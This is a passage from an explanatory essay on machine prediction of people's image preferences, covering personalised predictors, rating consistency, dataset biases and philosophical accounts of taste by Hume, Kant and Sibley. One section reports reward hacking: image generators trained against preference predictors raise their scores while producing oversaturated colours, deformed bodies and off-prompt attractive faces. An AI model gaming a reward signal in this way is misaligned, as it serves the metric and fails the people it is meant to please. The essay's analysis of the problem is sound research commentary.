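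The two-point lead over HPSv3 is weak evidence that the predictor had learned anything about the new users. Unlike HPSv3, it was trained on ratings of images from the same two generators, collected with the same slider, so it had an advantage in predicting shared taste. The researchers also chose how many rated images and similar users to use by comparing results on the test set. The 11 reported settings scored between 63.7% and 66.3%, with an average of 65.0%. Accuracy was also lower with 25 rated images than with 15, although more information about a person should help.

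A fairer comparison is between versions of the same predictor with and without the personal code. These figures are averages over the three datasets:

| | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| With the personal code | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without it | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The code improved predictions for known users by about two points but slightly worsened them for new users. Mixing the codes of five similar people evidently worked less well than learning a person's own code. Leaving out demographics lowered accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points.

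Maerten and colleagues then tested the predictor on pairs where users had opposite preferences. It correctly predicted 61.4% of 71,700 preferences for known users and 55.2% of 13,000 for new users. If the ceiling is between 74% and 79%, as for faces and abstract art, the predictor achieved between two fifths and half of the possible improvement over guessing for known users, but only about a fifth for new ones. Generated images may have a different ceiling.

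These results are the study's most direct evidence that disagreements between people are partly predictable. However, the researchers don't describe balancing the two sides of each conflict, so some of the points above 50% may have come from favouring the more popular image. The paper doesn't report HPSv3's score on the same pairs, which would have shown how many.

Leaving out near-ties raised the predictor's accuracy to almost 80%, but it raised HPSv3's by almost as much. The increase therefore mainly shows that strong preferences are easier to predict than weak ones, whether or not the predictor has information about the person.

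### Images tuned to one viewer

Maerten and colleagues also used the predictor to make new images for particular people. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator made an image from each, and the predictor scored the images for one user. The process was then repeated from the best prompt, for up to five rounds.

The researchers did this for six known users and 18 prompts, and collected 7,650 comparisons between the resulting images. They summarised the choices as scores on the Elo scale. If their scale follows the usual convention, the scores imply these chances of beating the untouched image:

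| | Score | Chance of beating the untouched image |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Untouched | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align, another general predictor | 922 | 37% |

This test, like the one of CropReward's new crops, is harder than predicting recorded choices. Images tuned with general predictors did worse than untuned images.

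Personalisation added 27 points, the gap between 1065 and 1038. A lead that small means people would choose the image tuned to them over one tuned to somebody else about 54% of the time. But it is more than half of the 49-point gain over the untouched image, so personalisation mattered at least as much as the general improvement.

With only six people, one or two with unusual tastes could account for much of the gap. Thousands of comparisons make the scores precise for these six, but are little help in estimating how much the scores would change with another six. The paper reports that the confidence intervals for both kinds of PAMELA image lie above the interval for the untouched images, but doesn't make the same claim about the difference between the two kinds. All six were also known users with learned codes, so the study doesn't show that the method works for new people.

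However, the study may underestimate how much people's tastes differ. The researchers told the language model to keep the subject of each prompt and change things like lighting, composition and colour, but people also have private tastes in subjects. Someone who always prefers pictures of dogs would benefit little from better lighting in a picture of a bookshelf. When Goree and colleagues asked their participants what they relied on, 59 said mainly the content of the photographs, 21 said mainly the style and 73 said both.

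### Criteria in words

Lee and colleagues built PIGReward, a predictor that describes a person's taste in words. A language model that can process images first writes an explanation for each of several choices the person has made. A second model uses these explanations to propose criteria for a new pair, scores both images on each criterion and adds up the scores. The method needs no further training for a new person and its reasoning is easy to inspect, although the explanations may not match the person's real reasons.

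Given a person's earlier choices, PIGReward correctly predicted 84.9% of choices in PIGBench, the researchers' own dataset of 75 people's rankings. GPT-4o, given the same earlier choices, was right for 64.2%, and the best predictor that didn't use them was right for 67.9%. The result is promising but imprecise, because the percentages are consistent with a test of just 53 pairs, of which PIGReward would have got 45 right. Its true accuracy could plausibly be between 73% and 92%. Personal taste should also be easier to detect in PIGBench than in choices between similar images, because the researchers kept only sets likely to divide people, and the images in each set differed in style and content.

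On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward's accuracy was only 63.8%. Lee and colleagues report 51.0% for PickScore on the same data, far below the 70.5% it achieved on the original test. With ties excluded, they report just 6.7% for HPS v2. Random guessing between two images would be right about half the time, so the procedure probably counted small differences in score as ties. The comparison with these older predictors is therefore of little use.

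### Personal weights on shared features

A method from October 2026 makes a stronger case that Pick-a-Pic contains predictable private taste. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, score every image on 50 features that are the same for all users. The features come from about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood. Each user then has a personal weight for each feature:

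score for user u = w₁(u) × feature₁ + w₂(u) × feature₂ + … + w₅₀(u) × feature₅₀

The method puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry model and finds the weights that best fit the user's earlier choices. For someone with few choices, it keeps the weights close to those of the average user.

Bai and colleagues tested 631 users on 50 choices each. A model with personal weights for each user correctly predicted 77.1% of the choices, while a version with the same weights for everyone predicted 69.5%. Both versions had the same kind of network and training data, so this comparison isolates the effect of personal weights, unlike the one between PAMELA's predictor and HPSv3. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points for every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training choices.

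Some of the gain may not come from taste. Successive pairs in Pick-a-Pic often share a prompt and one image, the winner of the previous choice. If a random split put some of these pairs in the training data and others in the test data, the weights could have fitted the features of a single winning image. To rule this out, researchers would have to test each user on prompts absent from that user's training data.

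Bai and colleagues also used the personal scores to generate images, which GPT-5.5 chose over the ordinary generator's in 63.0% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 based these choices on a profile it had written from each user's recorded choices, so the result shows that the images fitted the profile but not that the users liked them.

### Too little data, or the wrong features?

Personalised predictors usually improve on general ones by only a few points, even though private taste accounts for half or more of stable taste in laboratory studies of many kinds of image. The predictors may have too few examples from each person. Private taste may also depend on things that their image features barely capture, such as personal memories.

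Some evidence suggests that predictors need more data from each person. PIGReward became steadily more accurate as the number of earlier choices rose from one to eight. PAMELA's predictor did better on conflicting pairs for known users, who had contributed about 320 training ratings each, than for new users with 15. But it also had to represent the new users as mixtures of other people, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) trained a separate predictor for each rater on about 140 of that person's judgments of art. The predictions correlated with the same person's other ratings at only 0.20 to 0.40. The study attributes this to both noisy ratings and too little data, but its results can't separate the two.

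But the features matter too. In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) fitted a linear regression for each of 200 people in PARA and 200 in LAPIS, using 100 images per person. Each regression predicted the person's ratings from numbers inside a language model that can process images. Ryu and Yanaka then repeated the procedure with average ratings in place of the person's own. The table shows how closely the predictions based on one such model, Qwen3-VL 4B, matched each person's ranking of 50 other images.

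| | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on average ratings | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Own ratings, but only 11 named attributes | 0.60 | 0.47 |

With artworks, a person's own ratings were much more useful than the average. If ratings follow a bell curve, the two correlations correspond to putting about 70% and 64% of pairs in the right order. With photographs, a person's own ratings made almost no difference. The likely reason is that people in PARA mostly agreed with the average, so there was less individual taste to learn. When Ryu and Yanaka selected the 50 people who agreed with it least, training on each person's own ratings raised another model's correlation from 0.42 to 0.46. A shortage of examples can't explain the contrast between artworks and photographs, since everyone had 100.

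The last row shows the effect of describing images with 11 attributes from AADB, such as colour harmony, symmetry and lighting. These attributes were nearly sufficient for photographs, but for artworks they missed much of what the full set of numbers captured from the same 100 ratings. Some private taste that seems unpredictable with a short list of attributes is therefore predictable with a richer description of the image. An even richer description might make more of it predictable, but it could not include the viewer's personal memories.

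### Asking the same person again

Neither explanation applies if the remaining errors are mostly noise. To find out, researchers need to measure how consistent each user is, but Maerten and colleagues report no repeated ratings. Suppose PAMELA's users compared the same images twice and made the same choice 70% of the time. The best possible accuracy would then be between 70% and 82%, and a predictor at 66% might already be close to it. If they made the same choice 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy would be at least 90%, and the predictor would be missing a lot of their stable taste.

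In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked thirty people in their twenties to each rate 300 photographs from the PARA dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model also interviewed them, asking 35 questions about their tastes. The researchers trained predictors on 255 of each person's ratings and tested them on the other 45. More than two weeks later, the participants rated those 45 photographs again.

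The best predictor missed a person's original ratings by 0.55 points on average, less than the difference between the person's own two ratings. It combined a neural network with features that a language model devised from the interview. The interview added little, since the neural network alone missed by 0.56 points. Other participants' predictions were the least accurate, even though they had seen the person's 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. Their guesses leaned towards their own tastes.

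Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may predict people's taste at a given moment better than their own later ratings do. But this comparison favours the program, as does comparing a predictor with a second person, because the later rating adds noise of its own. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise with variance σ². The difference between a person's two ratings then has variance 2σ², while the error of a predictor that knew the stable opinion exactly would have variance σ². The predictor's average error would be about 71% (1/√2) of the average difference between the two ratings.

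A predictor can therefore come closer to a person's first ratings than their second ratings do and still miss a lot of their stable taste. An error of 0.55 would be the lowest possible only if the two ratings differed by about 0.78 points on average, and the real difference was probably smaller. People's second ratings were closer to their first ones than the best of five human guessers was for 14 of the 30 participants, compared with 22 for the program. If the two ratings had differed by 0.78 points, the second ratings would probably have beaten the best guesser for fewer than 14 participants. So some of the program's remaining error is likely to be stable taste that it failed to learn.

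A program can also reduce its error by learning how generously someone rates, not only which images they prefer. Ryu and Yanaka warn that a program can similarly improve a correlation that pools everyone's ratings just by raising or lowering all its scores for a particular person. A better test would compare each person's rankings of the images in the two sessions with the program's ranking.

Measuring consistency would show how much private taste is left to predict, but not why predictors miss it. To find out why, researchers would also need to vary the number of examples from each person. If accuracy keeps rising towards the ceiling as examples are added, the predictors lacked data. If it levels off well below the ceiling, people have stable preferences that the features or the model can't represent.

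## What happens when preference predictors are put to use

If a preference predictor has captured what people like, people should also like images chosen or made to score well on it. This is a harder test than matching recorded choices, because a predictor can do well on ordinary images and still give high scores to strange ones that no annotator ever saw. The results are mixed. People preferred the crops that a program made to score well on CropReward, but in PAMELA's preference study they preferred untouched images to those tuned with HPSv3.

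### Picking the best image or optimising for the score

The simplest way to use a preference predictor is to generate several images from one prompt and keep the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the generator, so the chosen image is one it could have produced anyway. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four images scores about 1.0 standard deviation above the generator's average, and the best of 100 scores about 2.5 above.

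If a predictor's score and people's liking correlate at c, an image k standard deviations above average in score will on average be c × k standard deviations above average in liking. With a correlation of 0.5, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 images gains about 1.25 standard deviations in liking. The rest of the gain in score comes from picking images that the predictor overrates.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad show how much selection alone can raise a score. An editing program produced up to 30 altered versions of each of 100 photographs, and they kept the version that LAION's aesthetics predictor scored highest. The average edit hardly changed the score, but the kept edits raised it by about 0.17 points on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Using a cycle of generic instructions, written without reference to the photograph, raised it by 0.19. One edit that the procedure temporarily kept gave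 a cat flat cartoon eyes. No person judged the results, so the higher scores may not mean better photographs.

Developers can also train the generator on the predictor's scores. In each round, the generator makes images, the predictor scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the generator may produce images it would almost never have made before, and the correlation between score and liking may not hold for those images.

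Other methods adjust the random noise from which the generator builds each image, rather than the generator itself. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, did this with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and the predictor HPSv2.1, an update of HPS v2. In 20 steps, the average score of images from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348, or about seven standard deviations. If the original scores followed a bell curve, finding an image with that score by selection alone would take many billions of images. The faces' attractiveness, as estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the higher-scoring images no longer matched the prompt.

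Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns. Training reinforces any change that raises the score, including changes that the predictor rewards by mistake. Making colours more vivid, for example, may be an easier way to raise the score than drawing a hand correctly.

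One common training method, GRPO, can make this worse. It generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that image:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. Differences too small to mean anything to a viewer can therefore influence training as strongly as large ones. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking. In its test with HPS v2, the score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated.

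### What the training does to images

The faults depend partly on the predictor. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro separately on several scores. Training on HPS v2 produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, oversaturated colours, and the images followed their prompts less well. Training on an object detector, which rewarded images for containing the requested objects, produced plain scenes with those objects in the middle. Every version also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

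To find out why, Hong and colleagues put together 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such an error. HPS v2 scored the image without the error higher in 53% of pairs, which is about what guessing would achieve. ImageReward did so in 68%, and an aesthetics predictor built on CLIP in only 42%. Detecting deformed bodies helps to predict choices between images from older generators, but these predictors evidently miss many of the errors that newer generators make.

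Training on HPS v2 still raised Janus-Pro's scores on WISE, an automatic benchmark, from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism and from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics. When Hong and colleagues added a second predictor that penalised structural errors, realism rose to 0.58 but aesthetics fell to 0.55.

Other faults appear late in training. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows images with people the prompt didn't ask for, and others that drift towards the look of animation. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), training on human preferences didn't lower the quality of individual images, but the images became much less varied. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. This keeps most images within the range where the predictor's scores are meaningful, but also limits how much the training can improve them.

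### When people judged the results

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with five methods and then had people judge the images. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part, and five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts. GenEval, in the last column, automatically tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for.

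| | HPSv2.1 score | Images people rated excellent overall | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 5.3% | 0.678 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 3.1% | 0.656 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 4.7% | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 3.7% | 0.585 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 3.9% | 0.668 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 29.4% | 0.665 |

Four of the methods raised the score from the predictor, HPSv2.1, but for each of them people rated a smaller share of images excellent. The smallest of these drops could easily be chance, but the percentages should have risen if HPSv2.1 were a reliable guide to what people like. The training gave some images excessive gloss and hard, bright edges.

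SRPO, the team's own method, used the same predictor in a different way. It scores each image twice, once with words for a desired quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one, and trains on the difference:

training signal = score with "realistic" wording − score with "artificial" wording

SRPO scores each image under two wordings of the prompt and subtracts one score from the other, so any bonus the image earns under both cancels out. This helps counter biases in the predictors. According to Shen and colleagues, HPS v2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images, and ImageReward to overexposed areas. With SRPO, the share of images that people rated excellent rose more than fivefold, while the HPSv2.1 score didn't change.

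The predictor had therefore learned something that could help a generator please people, even though its overall score was a poor target. But the researchers had to supply the direction themselves. They chose realism, a known weakness of FLUX.1-dev, and told the annotators to assess it. They also reimplemented two of the rival methods, and their versions may not have performed as well as the originals.

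### Typical, attractive and cheerful images

Some errors appear without any training. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic measures favour a typical-looking image over the one that matches the prompt. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond with only one small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

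The table shows how often people and programs picked the correct image in 900 such pairs. In the pairs that depict people, one image shows a less stereotypical person than the other.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human judges | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPS v2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
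| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

PickScore and HPS v2 gave the wrong image the higher score at least about two thirds of the time. This doesn't prove that they mispredict liking, because Roy and colleagues asked people which image matched the prompt better. Someone may prefer a picture of a cat even if the prompt asked for a cockroach. CLIPScore, which isn't trained on preferences, did just as badly, so the preference data can't be the only cause. A program that Roy and colleagues trained on similar pairs was right in 91% to 98% of cases, so a network can learn the distinction.

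With faces, the source of the bias is easier to trace. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. When the researchers compared only the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. They did so even when the instructions were to judge image quality, though less strongly than when the instructions were to follow their aesthetic preference. (They rated attractiveness after ranking, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.)

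Mannering and colleagues then used a program to alter 40 facial attributes one at a time. For four of five preference predictors, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute, from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators stressed fidelity. The predictors had learned a real tendency in people's choices, but it causes an error when a user asks for an unattractive face and the optimised image shows an attractive one.

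Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had already found a similar conflict with images that are ugly or unusual on purpose. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for things like murky lighting, blur or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The predictors scored both images against the rewritten prompt. A language model whose judgments agreed closely with people's decided which image fitted that prompt better.

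BLIP, which has no training on preferences, picked the better-fitting image 97% of the time. PickScore did so 85% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%. HPSv3 did far worse than PickScore here, even though it predicts people's choices better on the older benchmarks. BLIP is a much smaller network than HPSv3, so understanding the prompts can't have been the main obstacle.

HPSv3 had similar trouble with emotions. Guo and colleagues generated pictures expressing happiness and edited them to express something else. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time. It also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.9, while appealing AI-generated images typically get 10 to 15.

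Guo and colleagues accept that this follows from the developers' goal, which was to model general preference. They object to the goal itself, arguing that average taste shouldn't override what a user has asked for. One reply is that a default that pleases most people is practical. They answer that some generators already produce both conventional and deliberately unattractive images well, so users needn't give up either. The test also shows that knowing people generally like sharp, well-lit, cheerful pictures doesn't help much in predicting what someone who wants a bleak one will prefer.

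### Whose taste the score represents

LAION's aesthetics predictor has had more influence than its modest accuracy would suggest. LAION used it to select a large set of web images, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three sources:

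- About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site and had around 200 ratings each, from 2002 to 2012.
- Another 34% were AI-generated. The raters were 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings.
- The remaining 6% were web images that 18 volunteers had rated to help the predictor judge pictures with text in them.

In the last two sources, the typical image had a single rating. LAION's founder weighted the three sources according to his own "subjective taste".

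Taylor and colleagues then used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, a common threshold for high-quality images, and nearly all were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists. No Islamic, Egyptian, African or Oceanian work reached it. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, 208 of 214 street scenes and other works by Edouard Cortès reached the threshold, compared with only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings.

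Taylor and colleagues relate this pattern to Western taste but acknowledge that a bias towards flat, realistic pictures may explain part of it. The museum's European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Photographs of objects apparently score low wherever the objects come from. Taylor and colleagues also didn't ask anyone which works they liked. The low scores for abstract art could well match majority opinion, since most of Iigaya and colleagues' online raters seemed to prefer concrete images too.

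Optimisation can amplify biases about people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. Optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned varied subjects into White ones. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) disputes the usual explanation, arguing that predictors lower an edited image's score because of the editing itself, not the person's apparent group. This objection applies less to the attractiveness results, because HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in unedited photographs.

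The annotators behind newer predictors are better documented, but they still come from particular groups. Ma and colleagues report that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and present this group's familiarity with current fashion as an advantage.

### Differences between groups and within them

*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) drew on a wider range of voters. Through the crowdsourcing company Rapidata, 144,292 people in 145 countries cast more than two million votes on images from four generators. For about a third of the votes, people answered the question "Which image do you prefer?" without seeing the prompt. The other votes were about plausibility and match to the prompt.

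The researchers report the voters' continents, ages and genders, but not whether these groups preferred different images. Including many countries makes the average less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't show that people in different countries agree. The consensus wasn't strong either. Judging by the generators' scores, people would choose an image from the most popular one over an image from the least popular only 58% of the time. When Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad split the voters on 898 of the image pairs into two random halves, the halves' majorities agreed on just 67% of pairs.

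They also measured group differences directly, in three datasets of photographs and paintings that record facts about each rater. A person's rating of an image can differ from the image's average rating. The table shows how much of the variation in these differences could be predicted from the single most useful fact about the person, and from their ratings of other images.

| | Photographs (PARA) | Photographs (EVA) | Paintings (LAPIS) |
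|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fact about the rater | 0.4% (age) | None | 1.8% (interest in art) |
| The rater's own ratings of other images | 18% | 31% | 19% |

Raters therefore differed much more within groups than between them. Using all the recorded facts together was worse than ignoring them, because patterns in one set of raters didn't carry over to new ones. This agrees with Goree and colleagues' finding that demographics and image attributes together explained very little of people's disagreement with average ratings.

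These figures mostly reflect how generously people rate, not which images they like. To isolate differences in taste, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad compared people with more and less interest in art after removing each group's general generosity. When they split the raters in half, the remaining gaps between the groups on particular paintings in one half had no relation to the gaps in the other. Some comparisons involved as few as four raters per group, so they could have missed a modest difference. Groups can also differ sharply over particular subjects, as men and women did over the photographs of nude couples in OASIS. But knowing someone's age or interest in art is usually a poor substitute for knowing what else they like.

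### Rankings that depend on the request and the date

An overall ranking of image generators averages across different kinds of requests as well as different people. After analysing more than four million prompts, Arena concluded that a single ranking hid too much, and it added rankings for seven categories. About 43% of the prompts were for photorealistic or cinematic images, and about 10% were for 3D images. In January 2026, GPT-image-1.5 ranked first overall, but Nano-banana-pro ranked above it for 3D images. Qwen-image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits.

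These differences needn't come from taste, since a generator may be better at drawing faces than at lettering. But they show that the overall ranking depends on what users ask for. Arena also removed about 15% of prompts, including some that asked for a written CV or a video. The gaps between strong and weak generators then widened, as we would expect if people had been choosing almost at random when neither image could fulfil the request.

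Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target", because users' expectations and purposes change. It therefore trains its predictor on recent votes as well as old ones, though it doesn't report how quickly preferences shift. Without new votes, a predictor would describe what certain users liked during a certain period, so its accuracy could fall even if it had learned their preferences perfectly.

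However, votes can change without a change in anyone's taste. Suppose 70% of illustrators and 30% of photographers prefer a glossy style. If illustrators fall from 70% to 40% of a website's users, and photographers make up the rest, support for the style drops from 58% to 46% without anybody changing their mind. People may also tire of a style they have seen too often, or vote differently because the website has changed which generators it offers or how it displays the images.

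Arena's users choose whether to take part, what to ask for and when to leave, so researchers can't separate these causes using its votes. To do that, they would have to show the same people the same pairs of images years apart, under the same conditions, and vary what those people saw in between.

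## Does predictability show that taste is not arbitrary?

Someone who takes the success of preference predictors as proof that taste isn't arbitrary is relying on an argument like this:

1. Programs predict people's choices between new images better than chance.
2. Nobody can predict arbitrary choices better than chance.
3. Therefore, people's choices between images are not arbitrary.

The first premise is true, since PickScore and its successors have all done this. Whether the second is true depends on what "arbitrary" means.

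If "arbitrary" means random, the premise is true, but the argument shows only that choices are not entirely random. A predictor could reach 70% accuracy by learning a rule that settles 40% of choices, even if people made the other 60% by tossing a coin.

If "arbitrary" means groundless, the second premise is false, because conventions like driving on the right are easy to predict. Predicting preferences from the content of new images doesn't show that those preferences have grounds either, because conventions also extend to new cases. A program trained on photographs of formally laid tables could predict where people will put the fork in a new setting, even though putting it on the left is a convention.

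Preferences that come from human biology aren't conventions, but explaining why people like something doesn't show that it deserves to be liked. Even errors can be predictable. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, then the ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A program that always predicted "10 cents" would often predict people's answers correctly, even though those answers are wrong.

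Unpredictable judgments can also have good grounds. A critic might have had excellent reasons for admiring the first cubist paintings and still have surprised anyone who knew only the critic's earlier judgments.

### Liking a picture and judging it good

Preference datasets mostly record liking. Pick-a-Pic's users clicked on the image they preferred, and Goree and colleagues asked people which photograph they enjoyed more. A person who says "I like this picture" is describing their own reaction, whereas "This picture is beautiful" seems to be a claim that other people could reject. Someone can love a sentimental print that they consider bad art, or admire a grim altarpiece without enjoying it.

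In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant distinguishes enjoying a flower's smell from calling the flower beautiful. The smell delights one person and gives another a headache, and neither can require the other to agree. But someone who calls the flower beautiful claims that everyone should take pleasure in it. Kant adds that we can learn from experience that we look at an object with pleasure, but not that we may require the same pleasure of everyone else.

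Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by asking which image is more beautiful. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues point out in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* (2024) that people who call their day "beautiful" often mean only that they enjoyed it. The people who rated the beauty of the OASIS photographs may have used the word that way too. Leder and colleagues asked what most people would like, but the answers predict popularity, which is different from both beauty and enjoyment.

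Records of what people like could still be evidence of which pictures are good, if good pictures tend to please people who can appreciate them.

### Would Hume accept the average annotator?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume defends a view of this kind in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He holds that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a quality of the object, yet he thinks nobody consistently believes that all tastes are equally right. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume thinks people accept that tastes are equal only when the works being compared are close in quality.

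The benchmarks fit Hume's observation, because people agreed more often when the images came from generators of very different quality. However, many of those easy choices were about visible defects, whereas Hume was writing mostly about literature.

Hume explains agreement by saying that some qualities are naturally suited to please people. A person may fail to respond to them through prejudice or a lack of practice or "delicacy", the ability to notice small differences. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other tastes iron instead. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom.

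Hume defines the true standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics who have delicacy, good sense and practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He thinks such people are rare, so the average judgment of ordinary annotators isn't his standard.

Averaging does remove some of what Hume wanted to exclude. He says that a small disturbance or a lapse of attention can spoil a person's response, and such accidents mostly cancel out across many people. But faults that most annotators share remain in the average, and haste is probably one of them. Some of Ma and colleagues' annotators spent only seconds on each pair. Hume recommends looking at a work several times, because "a flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first encounter and some showy works please only at first.

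Selecting annotators for agreement, as Xu and colleagues did, could make matters worse, because it would have excluded the two wine tasters.

Experts are closer to the critics Hume had in mind, but they disagree too, as Zhao and colleagues' specialists in Chinese painting often did. This is compatible with Hume's view, because he allows for differences in which neither side is at fault. Some come from the customs of a person's time and country, and others from temperament. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it pointless to argue about which preference is right. Much of what personalised predictors learn could be differences of this kind.

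These allowances make Hume's theory difficult to test, since he can attribute any disagreement to a defect in one of the critics or to a harmless difference between them. A common objection is that the theory is also circular, because we recognise good critics by their liking for good works and good works by the approval of good critics. Hume replies that whether someone has delicacy or is free of prejudice is a question of fact.

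Researchers could test this reply by choosing people for their ability to spot small differences between images, without looking at their preferences. If Hume is right, these people's verdicts should agree with one another more than other people's do, and last longer. Ma and colleagues instead chose people by their verdicts, selecting annotators whose judgments matched those of professional artists. The benchmarks are also far too recent for Hume's other test, which is whether a work continues to please. His example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later.

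### Why Kant wouldn't count votes

Kant denies that any amount of agreement, even among excellent critics, can prove a judgment of taste. If someone sees a wood in the distance and everyone else sees a town, their reports are good evidence that it is a town. But if a hundred people praise a building that he doesn't find beautiful, their praise can't prove him wrong, though it may make him wonder whether his taste needs more practice.

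If a reader dislikes a poem, a critic can't prove the reader wrong by showing that the poem follows all the rules of good poetry, just as a list of delicious ingredients can't prove that a dish tastes good.

Yet Kant thinks that a judgment of taste still claims everyone's agreement. This creates a puzzle, which he calls the antinomy of taste. If the judgment rests on a concept, it seems we should be able to prove it, but if it doesn't, we seem to have no right to expect others to agree. Kant answers that the judgment rests on an indeterminate concept, an idea of something beyond the reach of the senses, and that such a concept can't supply a proof.

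He expects agreement because, in his view, a beautiful object pleases us by bringing imagination and understanding into free and harmonious interplay. Everyone needs these faculties to know or communicate anything, so what pleases one person in this way should please everyone.

The *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* also considers a view that resembles the use of consensus labels. On this view, a judgment of taste is correct only to the extent that many people agree with it, and they agree because they happen to be built alike. Kant rejects this view because it would make a judgment's claim to everyone's agreement an illusion.

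The level of agreement in a benchmark therefore can't confirm or refute his theory. People who merely happened to be alike would agree just as much, and he accepts that people make mistakes, for example by confusing a pleasant sensation with beauty. In his theory, only someone who takes pleasure in a particular tulip can make a judgment of taste about it, and he calls "all tulips are beautiful" a generalisation from many such judgments. A preference predictor's score for a new image is also a generalisation from other cases, so it isn't a judgment of taste, however accurately it predicts what people will like.

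However, this position leaves no clear way to tell a correct judgment from a confident mistake. Kant describes a young poet who insists that his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think, but changes his mind years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment. Kant regards this as an improvement. A sceptic could say that the poet has just absorbed the public's taste.

### Does a trained network refute Sibley?

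In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no description of an object in non-aesthetic terms, however complete, can guarantee that a word like "graceful", "delicate" or "garish" applies to it. Pale colours and gentle curves count towards calling a vase delicate, but another vase with the same features might be merely insipid. Features can rule a word out, since a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. But to know that a word does apply, a person has to use taste to perceive the quality.

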